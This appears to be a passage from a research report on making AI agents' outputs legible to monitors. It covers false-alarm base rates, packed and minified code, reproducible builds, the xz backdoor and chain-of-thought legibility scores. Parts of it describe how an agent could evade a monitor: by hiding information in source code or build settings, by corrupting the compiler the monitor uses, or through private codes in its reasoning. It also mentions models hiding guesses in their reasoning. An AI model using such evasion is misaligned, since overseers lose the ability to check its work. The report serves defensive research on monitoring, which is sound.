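These results support the claim in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* that legibility can reduce efficiency, mainly because writing text takes time. They give less support to the idea that illegible outputs are generally better, because text was about as accurate as vectors in most of the tests on messages. The clear exception involved documents too long for one agent to read.

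But the researchers mostly used models that had learned to work in text, and didn't train them to communicate in any other way. The gains could be larger for agents trained together on vector messages from the start. The report also cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which discusses the model's tendency to write illegible reasoning after being trained for performance. The experiments therefore measure what developers lose by requiring text from current models, and a developer would have to repeat them with each new generation.

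A company can require its own agents to keep their messages legible, even if this slows them down. The report treats legibility collapse as a greater concern among agents from many organisations that meet on the open internet, where nobody has the authority to keep messages readable. If a company insisted on text there, other agents might choose faster partners.

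## Field measurements of false alarms on legitimate files and code

Most of the tests described so far used material that researchers had prepared, often with as many bad examples as good ones. A deployed monitor would see almost nothing but legitimate work, so even with a low error rate, most of its alarms could be false. For more than 20 years, security researchers have studied how scanners treat legitimate files, so there is better evidence on false alarms than on most other drawbacks of a legibility rule.

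### The base-rate argument

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 artifacts a day, of which 10 are harmful. If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is true.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of artifacts that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

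P(harmful | flagged) = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

When p is tiny, f largely determines the result. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed and changes only f.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 11 out of 12 alerts would be false. Catching more of the harmful artifacts hardly helps. At a false-positive rate of 1%, catching all ten would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.09% to 0.1%.

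Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. His hypothetical site logged 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of which came from two attempted break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

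The number of false alarms people will tolerate is harder to establish. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. By that standard, the monitor in the table would need a false-positive rate below 0.001%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that the field still lacked a clear understanding of what counts as a low rate.

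*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later attributed to the base rate. They warned against tuning the detector much further, because it might then miss real attacks, and preferred to have analysts sort through the alerts. That is reasonable for a few dozen alerts a day, but reading 10,000 alerts at one minute each would take 167 hours, and the analysts would see about 1,100 false alerts for every real one.

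A developer can reduce alerts by having the monitor judge larger units. Axelsson grouped his records into events of ten, so at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 events, the site would have about one false alarm a day instead of ten. A monitor could likewise give the retailer's six-item code change a single verdict, but that verdict would be harder to get right, and a false alarm would hold up all six items.

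### Two different rules

This arithmetic applies to a harm rule, under which the monitor flags what looks harmful. Under a legibility rule, the monitor flags what it can't read, so it can correctly judge a file unreadable and still block legitimate work. A more accurate detector doesn't prevent these false positives. The developer has to give the monitor better tools or have the agent produce plainer files.

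A rule against harmful outputs can't replace a rule requiring legible ones, because a scanner can't detect harm in content it can't read. *Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023) reports that commercial scanners detected almost no known ransomware inside password-protected archives, even though they recognised the same ransomware as plain files.

Scanners often mix the two rules by treating an unreadable file as a sign of harm. Studies of ordinary Windows programs show that this can cause many false alarms.

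### Packed Windows programs

A packed program has been compressed or encrypted and restores itself when it runs. Software companies pack programs to protect their intellectual property or prevent unlicensed use. Malware authors do it to hide what a program does.

In two studies, packing was very weak evidence that a program was malicious. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined programs that a security company had collected from its customers over about three years. About 75% of the malicious programs were packed, but so were up to 50% of the benign ones. The paper also cites a study of three million downloads in 2014, in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign ones used known packers.

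The researchers then trained a classifier to detect malware without running the programs. In the first experiment, they trained it on 3,956 unpacked benign programs and 3,956 packed malicious ones. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked benign programs but 23.4% of 12,647 packed benign ones, because it had partly learned to detect packing.

Adding packed benign programs to the training data helped, but when all the benign examples were packed, the false-positive rate on unpacked programs rose from 3.2% to 16.2%. Aghakhani and colleagues also left one of nine packers at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on programs packed with it. The false-positive rate was 5% for two of the packers, but 44%, 47% and 83% for three others.

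Commercial products did no better. In February 2019 the researchers submitted 6,000 benign programs for each packer to VirusTotal, a service that runs many scanners on the same file. Six products that used machine learning flagged between 67% and 92% of them. In another test, the researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, and more than ten scanners flagged 564 of them (92%).

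The rates come from programs that the researchers packed themselves. Ordinary packed software may be flagged less often because scanners can recognise well-known products. The type of packer also matters. In a similar experiment in 2013, at least ten scanners flagged 96.7% of the benign files packed with three of the packers, but none of those packed with UPX. UPX is easy to reverse, so the scanners could presumably inspect the original program and had no reason to distrust the file for being packed.

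False alarms can also affect later monitors. Researchers often label their training data with VirusTotal's verdicts, so a packed benign program that scanners flag by mistake becomes an example of malware for the next classifier. A developer who trained a new monitor on an old one's verdicts would risk the same problem.

### Minified and obfuscated JavaScript

Web code is a better test of a legibility rule because it includes both scripts obfuscated on purpose and minified scripts, which are hard to read only as a side effect of being made smaller.

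For *Anything to Hide?*, Skolka, Staicu and Pradel (2019) collected scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites. Removing duplicates and very small or large files left 424,023 scripts. A neural network classified 38.5% of these as minified or obfuscated, but only 0.67% as obfuscated. Five experienced developers judged a sample of the scripts, and the network had missed some that they considered minified or obfuscated, so 38.5% is probably slightly too low.

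Moog, Demmel and colleagues (2021), in *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, found a much higher figure. In September 2020, 68.6% of the 46,238 scripts they studied from the 10,000 most popular websites were transformed. The two studies differ partly because popular sites minify more, and partly because Moog and colleagues included files of up to two megabytes. Skolka and colleagues stopped at 40 kilobytes, which excludes many common libraries even after minification. The studies nearly agree on obfuscation, which Moog and colleagues found in 0.4% of scripts.

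Code that developers share with one another is much more readable. In the 10,000 most downloaded packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, 8.7% of scripts were transformed and 0.25% were obfuscated. Much of this code runs on servers, where download size matters less.

Moog and colleagues also examined three collections of malicious scripts from 2015 to 2017, of which the classifier labelled only 29%, 66% and 73% as transformed. These figures are too low, because a manual check of 100 malicious scripts labelled regular found that only 25 were. Most of the others had scrambled names but an otherwise ordinary structure. Even so, some malicious code was fully readable, while most harmless code on popular websites was not.

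Marc Rennhard and his coauthors have argued that a detector of obfuscated scripts would be valuable because few benign scripts are obfuscated. The prevalence figures support that premise, but even a small share of benign scripts can far outnumber the harmful ones. If 0.4% of a million benign scripts were obfuscated, a perfect detector of obfuscation would flag 4,000 of them. If there were only ten harmful scripts among them, nearly every alert would concern a benign script. The detector would be more useful for deciding which scripts need a readable version than for finding attacks.

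### Compressed or encrypted data

A developer might want to allow compressed files and block encrypted ones. Both look random, so researchers have tried more sensitive tests to tell them apart.

Casino, Choo and Patsakis (2019) designed HEDGE for network traffic. The method combines several standard tests of randomness. It classified 94.7% of 64-kilobyte packets correctly, but only about 69% of one-kilobyte packets. Short pieces of data are harder to classify because they give a poor estimate of how often each byte value occurs.

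De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, trained a neural network called EnCoD on fragments from 16 types of file to distinguish compressed data from encrypted data. Its average accuracy rose from about 82% on 512-byte fragments to 92% on eight-kilobyte fragments. These averages exclude xz, a format that compresses so well that no method could reliably distinguish it from encrypted data in small fragments. Even at eight kilobytes, EnCoD's accuracy on xz was only 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

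Recent work has improved on this only modestly. In *When Entropy Is Not Enough*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2026) combined three models that examine the order of the bytes, their pattern when arranged as an image, and how often each value occurs, and improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over earlier methods. If the full gain applied to eight-kilobyte fragments, accuracy would be about 96.5%. If error rates were equal on both kinds of data, the classifier would still wrongly flag 350 of every 10,000 compressed fragments.

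Whole files are easier to classify. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) cites a method that was over 99.5% accurate at separating unencrypted files from fully encrypted ones. But a 0.5% error rate on legitimate files would still mean 50 false alarms per 10,000.

The 2021 paper advises against relying on any one of these methods for automated decisions, such as blocking traffic. A monitor of AI agents rarely needs to rely on one, because it can try to decompress the whole file. The classifiers are more useful for setting priorities. EnCoD took less than a millisecond per fragment, so a developer could use it to decide which of a million old files to open first.

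### Package registries and AI reviewers

Public package registries, like monitors of coding agents, must check a constant stream of code from untrusted authors. In *Bad Snakes* (2023), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed administrators of PyPI, the main registry for Python, and tested three malware scanners. The administrators considered even a false-positive rate of 0.1% too high, but the scanners' rates were between 15% and 97%. Stricter thresholds reduced the false alarms but made the scanners miss so much malware that they were no longer useful. Similarly, StegoGuard-LM's strict setting avoided flagging clean responses but missed nearly all the synonym messages.

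These scanners mostly looked for suspicious patterns, such as code that opens a network connection, which legitimate packages also do routinely. Language models can take more context into account, but *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reported that they also raised many false alarms. Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, had the two coding agents look for security flaws in 11 large open-source web applications. Claude Code found 46 real flaws, but only 14% of its reports were correct, so people had to read about 330 reports to find them. Codex found 21, with 18% of its reports correct. Semgrep competes with such tools, and both agents used mid-2025 models that are far weaker than today's, so the results are better evidence of how much reading a reviewer can create than of how current models perform.

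Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives a more relevant false-alarm rate. In this mode, a model reviews an agent's actions before they take effect and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user wanted. In testing, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

The two sets of percentages measure different things. Semgrep's figures imply that 86% of Claude Code's reports were false, while Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of legitimate actions that its reviewer blocked. A reviewer that blocks very few legitimate actions can still raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. If ten in a million actions were harmful, Anthropic's error rates would produce about eight true alerts and 4,000 false ones. Comparing products therefore requires the number of legitimate items reviewed as well as the number of alerts.

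### How much ordinary work a legibility rule would catch

The prevalence studies allow a rough estimate of the false positives from a legibility rule. The table compares a monitor that can't follow minified code with one that can and so flags only obfuscated code. It counts all the scripts as legitimate, as Moog and colleagues did with theirs.

| Source of the code | Flagged if the monitor can't follow minified code | Flagged if it can |
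|---|---|---|
| 10,000 most popular websites | 68.6% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 most popular websites | 38.5% | 0.67% |
| 10,000 most downloaded npm packages | 8.7% | 0.25% |

A strict rule would therefore stop between a tenth and two thirds of ordinary JavaScript. It would also stop up to half of benign Windows programs just for being packed. A monitor that could read only source code would stop all benign Windows programs, because they consist of machine instructions.

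The rule would affect even more deliveries if one unreadable file held up everything sent with it. Only 8.7% of the npm scripts were transformed, but 15% of the packages contained at least one transformed script, as did 89% of the 10,000 most popular websites.

Better tools reduce the false alarm rate for scripts to well under 1%, but even at 0.25%, a million legitimate scripts would produce 2,500 false alarms. That is too many for people to examine individually, so a legibility rule is practical at this scale only if most of its rejections can be resolved without human review.

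### What changes when the author is an agent

People who wrote existing software have their own reasons for making files hard to read, and a scanner can't stop them. But a developer using an agent can have it submit readable source and leave the packaging to the monitor. The retailer owns the code its agent writes, so the agent doesn't need to protect it from the retailer's reviewers.

A false positive also does less harm, because the monitor can return an unreadable script to the agent and ask for a plainer version. This usually adds only a short delay and some extra computing. Anthropic's auto mode handles blocked actions similarly. It tells the agent why the reviewer objected, the agent looks for another approach, and a person gets involved only after repeated blocks. If agents wrote code like the code on npm and could fix 95% of their unreadable scripts, the share that needed further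 attention would fall from 8.7% to about 0.4%. The 95% is an assumption, but an agent that has just written a script should usually be able to provide the source.

An agent may not have a readable version of code that someone else wrote. Skolka and colleagues found that 55% of the scripts that websites loaded from other sites were minified or obfuscated, compared with 30% of the sites' own scripts. When an agent adds a minified library to a project, the monitor can download the library from its publisher and check that the agent's copy is identical. A match shows where the code came from, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

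Having the monitor do the packaging may also change how the code behaves. Skolka and colleagues ran popular minifiers and obfuscators on ten JavaScript libraries with extensive tests, and only about half of the resulting code behaved exactly like the original. The tools have probably improved since 2019, but the developer should test the version the monitor releases as well as the version the agent wrote.

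A harm rule benefits much less than a legibility rule from the developer's control over the agent. A legitimate command to delete old customer records looks dangerous no matter how clearly the agent writes it. The agent can explain the command, but a misbehaving agent could give the same explanation. The base-rate problem therefore remains for any monitor that judges intent or effects, even when every file is readable.

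A developer also can't assume that error rates measured on human work will hold for agents. Aghakhani and colleagues' classifier had false-positive rates between 5% and 83% on packers that were new to it, and a new model's coding habits could be just as unfamiliar to a monitor. The developer has to measure the rate on legitimate work from its own agents and repeat the measurement when the model changes. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent legitimate artifacts, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate below 0.01% with that confidence therefore takes about 30,000 artifacts with no false alarms, and people have to confirm that those artifacts are legitimate.

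## Rules that already demand readable software

Browser makers and Linux distributions already refuse some software that their reviewers can't read or rebuild. Their rules are the closest thing to a long trial of a legibility requirement, because they cover many thousands of programs by authors the reviewers can't supervise. There is little published evidence of how much malicious code the rules keep out, but the exemptions and complaints are public.

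### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, and it can often read the pages its user visits. *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (Wagner, 2018) announced in October 2018 that Google would no longer allow obfuscated code in the Chrome Web Store, which then had more than 180,000 extensions. The ban applied immediately to new extensions, and developers had 90 days to bring existing ones into compliance. It also covered any code that an extension downloads, so a developer couldn't submit a readable extension that later fetched obfuscated code.

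Google said that over 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions it blocked contained obfuscated code, and that obfuscation made extensions much harder to review. Wagner also argued that obfuscation does little to protect an author's secrets, because the code runs on the user's computer, where a determined person can work out what it does.

Although 70% of bad extensions were obfuscated, the share of obfuscated extensions that were bad could have been much lower. Suppose one extension in 1,000 was malicious, and 0.4% of the legitimate ones were obfuscated, the rate that Moog and colleagues found for scripts on popular websites. The store would then have had about 126 malicious obfuscated extensions and about 720 legitimate ones. Most developers affected by the ban would have been honest, although they could keep their extensions by submitting readable code.

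Google's *Code Readability Requirements* still allow minification, including combining several files into one. Wagner wrote that minified code is much easier to review than obfuscated code and usually runs faster. In *Question about Chrome Extension file naming and source maps*, Jagadeesh Ch (2025) asked about using random file names and leaving out the files that link minified code to its source. A Google employee replied that both were acceptable. Most scripts on popular websites are minified, so a rule that also banned minification would probably have affected far more developers.

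Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asks for more. Under Mozilla's *Add-on Policies*, an extension may contain minified or machine-generated code, but the author must also submit the original source and build instructions. Mozilla's *Source code submission* explains that a malware author could otherwise submit harmless source alongside a minified file that does something else. The reviewer therefore builds the extension from the source, and the result must be identical to the author's version. The build tools must be open source and run on the reviewer's own computer. Mozilla can reject or block an extension whose author doesn't comply.

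Mozilla bans obfuscated code even when the author supplies the source. It defines obfuscation partly by intention, as a change "intended to make it difficult for a human to understand". A monitor can't observe an agent's intentions, so this definition is less useful for agents than the rebuild test. Mozilla also forbids extensions from hiding what they do by letting an outside data file determine which parts of the code run. A developer who checks only code would need a similar rule, because a readable program can take its instructions from an unreadable file.

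Complaints about these rules mostly concern time and copying. A post on Mozilla's forum, *How about a standard script for source code submissions?*, proposed a standard template, arguing that everyone's time is wasted when each author writes a different build script that reviewers have to check and get to run. Mozilla now publishes a default build environment with exact versions of the operating system and tools. A company can go further and require all its agents to use one build script.

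Ilia P (2023), in *Readable code for Review, but obfuscated for users*, asked why Google couldn't review an extension's readable code and then obfuscate it to keep competitors from copying it. Mozilla partly addresses this concern by showing submitted source only to a small group of reviewers. A legibility rule for agents could work the same way, since only the monitor needs to be able to read an output.

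### The form a programmer would edit

Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, has a broader rule. Its Free Software Guidelines require every program to include its source code. Debian's reviewers generally take "source" to mean the preferred form for making changes, a definition from the GNU General Public License. Anyone can open a minified script in a text editor, but a programmer would change the original and minify it again, so a package that contains the minified script must also include the original.

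This definition works for any format and doesn't require reviewers to measure readability. But it assumes that authors prefer to work on something people can read. An AI agent may be able to edit minified code almost as easily as the original, and could honestly describe the minified version as its preferred form. A developer should therefore ask for the form that the monitor or a human programmer would choose to edit.

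The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) scans a million open-source projects every week with Scorecard, an automated tool that rates their security practices from 0 to 10. One of its checks looks for executable files in a project's source repository, the shared folder that records every version of the code. OpenSSF says such files "cannot be reviewed", so they could be out of date or malicious. It also warns that a project storing a finished program may lose the ability to build a working one.

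The check counts minified JavaScript as an executable. It exempts documentation, source code generated by another tool, and scripts that people can read and run in the same form. Failing the check only lowers a project's score, and OpenSSF says the scores include false positives and aren't meant as requirements for every project.

Test files have caused many of the difficulties. OpenSSF acknowledges that many projects keep binary files only for testing. In one OpenSSF discussion, developers at the software company JetBrains objected that most of the files behind their low score were in folders called "testData". Scorecard already ignored folders called "testdata", but the capital D prevented a match. OpenSSF has since added an experimental feature that lets maintainers label flagged files as test data. The label helps honest maintainers explain a low score, but it doesn't verify what the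 files contain.

### How a reproducible build works

Requiring source doesn't ensure that the finished program came from it. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, points out that most people install ready-made binaries, and that even those who build the binaries don't really know whether they correspond to the source. With a reproducible build, anyone can check this in four steps:

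1. **Fix the inputs.** The builder records the exact source, compiler, libraries and settings. Debian stores the details of the build environment in a file that accompanies the package.
2. **Remove incidental differences.** Build tools often insert the current time or the name of the folder they ran in, or list files in whatever order the disk returns them. The builder substitutes a fixed date and folder name, and sorts the files.
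3. **Build the program twice.** Two people follow the same instructions on separate machines.
4. **Compare the hashes.** If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, because changing a single bit would produce a different hash.

Levsen lists timestamps as the most common cause of mismatches, followed by folder names. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, maintains a tool that shows where two files differ. Another makes a file system behave unpredictably so that programmers find ordering problems before anyone else tries to rebuild their software.

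A monitor can use the same procedure to accept a binary without reading it. Suppose S is the source, E is the build environment, and B is the agent's binary. The monitor reads S, fixes E, and confirms that

B = build(S, E)

The source and the environment then fully determine the binary, so the binary adds no residual capacity. The agent can still hide information in the source. It could also hide information in its choice of compiler settings, so the monitor should choose those settings instead.

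As Levsen emphasises, insecure software remains insecure when someone builds it reproducibly, so the monitor still has to judge the source.

### Coverage after twelve years

By May 2026 Debian contributors had spent 12 years on reproducibility and fixed 4,347 bugs that prevented it, about one a day. The table shows the progress of Debian and other software collections. The Debian figures come from Levsen, the IzzyOnDroid figure from Reproducible Builds (2026), and the other two from studies that Reproducible Builds summarised in July.

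| Software | Share reproducible |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, packages that work on any processor | 98.3% |
| Debian's next release, packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs | 97.2% |
| Older F-Droid Android apps that had once been reproducible | 78% |
| IzzyOnDroid Android apps | 66.7% |
| Rebuilds of popular Python packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the tool |

Progress on the remaining Debian packages has been slow. In an older series of tests, the share of reproducible packages rose only from 93.2% in the 2017 release to 96.9% in the 2023 release.

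Debian also introduced the requirement gradually. In 2017 its policy was that packages should be reproducible. In May 2026 *bits from the release team* announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". According to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, packages that fail the reproducibility check have been unable to enter the testing version of Debian 14 since 9 May. The block covers new packages and those that used to be reproducible, but Debian doesn't yet remove older packages that never were. The release team can grant exceptions and ignore failures on particular types of processor.

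By the time Debian made the rule binding, about 97% of its packages already complied, so it blocked relatively few. A company could introduce a legibility rule for agents the same way, by measuring how many outputs fail, fixing the common causes, and only then blocking new failures.

Without this preparation, a rebuilt package may not match the published one. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the Python package index, and found few exact matches. They then wrote a tool that ignores differences classed as harmless. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, it accepted 60.2% from one of the two rebuilding systems and 78.9% from the other. The tool greatly reduces false alarms, but an author could hide information in any detail it ignores. The monitor can prevent this by releasing its own rebuilt package instead of the author's, as it can with a recompressed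 archive.

Reproducibility can also be lost over time. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a store for open-source Android software, had confirmed as reproducible. They rebuilt 83%, and 94% of those were identical to the originals, which gives the 78% overall in the table. Missing dependencies, the other software that an app needs, caused 76% of the failed rebuilds. A company that wants to check an agent's work years later therefore has to keep copies of the tools and libraries as well as the source.

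The work has had some unexpected benefits. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that investigating why a package had stopped being reproducible revealed a problem with the security policies of AppArmor, a Linux tool that restricts what programs can do.

### Trust in the compiler

Two machines can produce identical binaries and both be wrong if they use the same corrupted compiler. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The compiler also recognises its own source, and tampers with new versions of itself in the same way. The compiler's author can then remove the tampering from the source. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the old one will still be corrupt.

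In the 2000s David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its source, and A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles s. The tester needs a second compiler, T, with a different origin:

X = T(s)
Y = X(s)

X and an untampered A come from the same source, so they should do the same thing, including when they compile s, though they won't be identical because different compilers produced them. Y should therefore match A bit for bit. If it does, A corresponds to its source unless T contains the same tampering. The test works only if the compiler's build is reproducible.

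Another approach is to start with a program so small that a person can check it by hand, and use it to build larger and larger tools. In 2023 developers of the GNU Guix distribution built its packages from a starting program of 357 bytes. Users still have to trust the hardware and operating system that run the build.

Few companies will go this far for an agent's routine work. It is more practical to prevent the agent from changing the compiler, minifier or formatter that the monitor uses. Otherwise the agent could pass the rebuild test by corrupting the tool that performs it.

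### The serde_derive binary

In 2023, Rust programmers argued over an unreadable file. Serde is a popular Rust library for converting data to and from formats such as JSON. Its companion package, serde_derive, writes much of the conversion code during compilation. According to Slashdot's *Rust Users Push Back as Popular 'Serde' Project Ships Precompiled Binaries*, serde_derive had been downloaded more than 171 million times.

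David Tolnay, the maintainer of serde_derive, began shipping part of it as a precompiled binary for a common type of Linux computer. According to his figures in Serde's public discussion, the package's build time fell from 9.2 seconds to 0.8. The binary then ran on programmers' computers whenever they compiled software that used serde_derive, often without their knowledge.

In Serde's discussion of the change, a packager for Fedora, a Linux distribution, explained that it can't redistribute ready-made binaries, with very few exceptions such as firmware. Others reported that the change had broken their build systems. The developers of rust-analyzer, a widely used programming tool, refused to use the new versions because they relied on "opaque non-reproducible binary blobs". Some programmers stayed on an old version in public protest.

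Tolnay at first replied that the binary was the only supported option and suggested that his critics propose official support for ready-made components in Rust's package system. But after further argument he phased out the binary, as Reproducible Builds (2023) reported.

The objections concerned what the binary could contain, but nobody in the discussion reported finding anything malicious in it, so Fedora's rule apparently produced a false positive. Rejecting the binary added 8.4 seconds to each build, or about 2.3 hours of computing a day for a company that built the package 1,000 times a day. Debian's rule would have required the source, but users might still have saved that time because Debian compiles packages before distributing them. The OpenSSF check would have flagged the binary only if it was in the source repository, since Scorecard doesn't inspect published packages.

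A rule requiring reproducible builds would have been the least disruptive. Programmers could have used the faster build with some assurance about what they were running, because outsiders could have rebuilt the binary and checked that they got the same file. A company can get the same benefit for its agents by compiling reviewed source once and reusing the result.

### Malicious code in xz test files

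The same kind of worry later proved justified. On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that xz, a compression program and library found on many Linux systems, contained malicious code. Freund had noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power. Some of the malicious code was in files presented as test data. Another part was absent from the project's public repository and appeared only in the release archives, the source packages that Linux distributions download.

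Reproducible builds would not have caught this, because two independent machines working from the same tampered archive would have produced identical malicious binaries. The OpenSSF check would probably have missed it too. It looks for executables, and these files looked like compressed samples, which a compression program has good reason to include.

A ban on binary test files would have stopped the xz backdoor, as Kofler argued in a Fedora discussion. But Zbigniew Jędrzejewski-Szmek had warned there against applying a ban too rigidly. The developers of systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems, test it with samples of network traffic and deliberately damaged log files. Without these files, the project would lose valuable tests, and ordinary bugs could go undetected.

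Debian's idea of source suggests a less drastic rule, requiring authors to supply readable instructions for generating each test file. One reader of LWN, a Linux news site, proposed that reviewers ask where such files came from and regenerate them to check that they match, but acknowledged that overworked maintainers struggle to find the time. Another reader, nix (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, suggested creating damaged samples by compressing data with xz and then corrupting the result with standard tools. A large file without such instructions would have looked suspicious. Undamaged samples are harder to generate reliably, because a faulty version of xz could produce faulty samples and then pass its own tests.

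This rule would be easier to apply to agents than to volunteers. An agent that creates a test file has usually just written or run the commands that produced it, so it can submit them with little extra work. For samples that nobody can regenerate, such as recordings of real network traffic, the developer can build the finished program somewhere that doesn't contain the test files, so they can't affect what goes into it. The tests can still use the files afterwards.

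Comparing the release archive with the repository would have exposed the part that existed only in the archive. It would also have flagged many harmless releases, because authors often add generated files when they prepare an archive. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied 2,984 Python packages, in work that Reproducible Builds summarised in July 2026. The usual method, matching a release to its repository by version label, appeared to work for 85% of the packages. Checking the other 15% would have meant auditing more than 10.3 million code changes. Matching files by their content instead reduced the total to under 65,000.

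Debian has started to check this step as well. Reproducible Builds (2025) noted in December that a Debian developer could still upload a source archive that differed from the original author's, and described a new service that looks for such differences. A later service, Debaudit, checks whether Debian's source packages are faithful to their origins (longform.social). A company can avoid most of this work for its own agents by building every release directly from the repository the monitor has reviewed, leaving no separate archive to compare.

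## What AI agents have been observed to emit

Browser makers and Linux distributions wrote their legibility rules for human authors, who often have a reason to make a file hard to read. How much such a rule would catch from AI agents depends on what they produce when nobody has trained them to hide anything. Developers now score how readable their models' reasoning is, OpenAI has monitored its own coding agents at work, and outside investigators have read the messages that agents exchanged during a real attack. These observations cover reasoning, commands and messages much better than images or archives.

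### Scores for visible reasoning

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind researchers had a language model grade other models' chains of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is how easily the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning without help. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the text. The scales are independent. A complete explanation in German of a geometry question asked in English gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from.

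The researchers graded the model's text only on hard questions that it had answered correctly. They excluded easy questions because a model may be able to answer them without writing anything down, so its text may not show how it reached the answer. They excluded wrong answers because these often come with confused reasoning, which would lower the legibility score for a lack of ability.

They tested the grader by damaging good reasoning, for example by encoding it or filling it with nonsense. Its legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%. They then scored five models, using first Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader.

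| Model | Legibility (Pro / Flash as grader) | Coverage (Pro / Flash as grader) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% / 99.7% | 99.4% / 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% / 99.9% | 97.9% / 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% / 99.6% | 96.7% / 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% / 97.8% | 98.1% / 97.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% / 93.6% | 95.3% / 94.0% |

No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility. The grader mostly flagged circular or convoluted reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. The gaps in coverage are more worrying for monitoring. Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and GPT-OSS sometimes gave a solution that did not appear in its reasoning.

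Changing the grader lowered Qwen3's legibility score by 3.7 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models under the first grader. Developers therefore have to use the same grader when checking whether a new model is less legible than the last one.

These high scores come from exam-style questions and from models with no reason to hide anything. The researchers acknowledge that the scores might overestimate how well a monitor could follow a model in practice. They also advise against training models to score well, since the scores would then stop being a reliable warning.

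Davies and Bearman (2026) recommend in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers regularly publish legibility scores on this scale. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report some evidence of legibility, but define and measure it differently, so nobody can rank the three companies' current models by legibility. Google DeepMind comes closest to following the recommendation. It described the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but also said the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones.

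### Odd wording in the reasoning

Some reasoning is harder to follow than these scores suggest. Davies and Bearman cite a 2025 study by Schoen and coworkers in which frontier models departed from standard English and used words in ways that seem unnatural to human readers. The passage from o3 that Anwar and colleagues couldn't interpret is another example. More recently, an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents included "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from their reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that OpenAI added these because readers would have struggled with the originals.

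The odd words could be a shorthand that means something to the model. They could help the model by giving it extra computation while it writes, without reflecting what it is computing. They could also be a private code, or a habit left over from training that does nothing. A developer could try to tell these explanations apart by changing the odd passages and checking whether the model still gets the right answer.

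| Explanation | If the developer deletes the passage | If the developer replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls | A correct plain-English version works as well |
| Scaffolding | Accuracy falls | Filler of the same length works about as well |
| Private code | Accuracy falls | Even a faithful paraphrase lowers accuracy |
| Leftover habit | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy stays the same |

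As with the paraphrase test Anwar and colleagues tried, the results would rarely be this clear. A passage could also serve more than one purpose.

Oddly worded output may be a shorthand, scaffolding for reasoning, or a leftover habit, and each calls for a different response. A monitor could learn a shorthand from examples, but no translator can recover reasoning from scaffolding, because the words don't contain it. A leftover habit is harmless, so a monitor that blocked every oddly worded passage would produce false positives.

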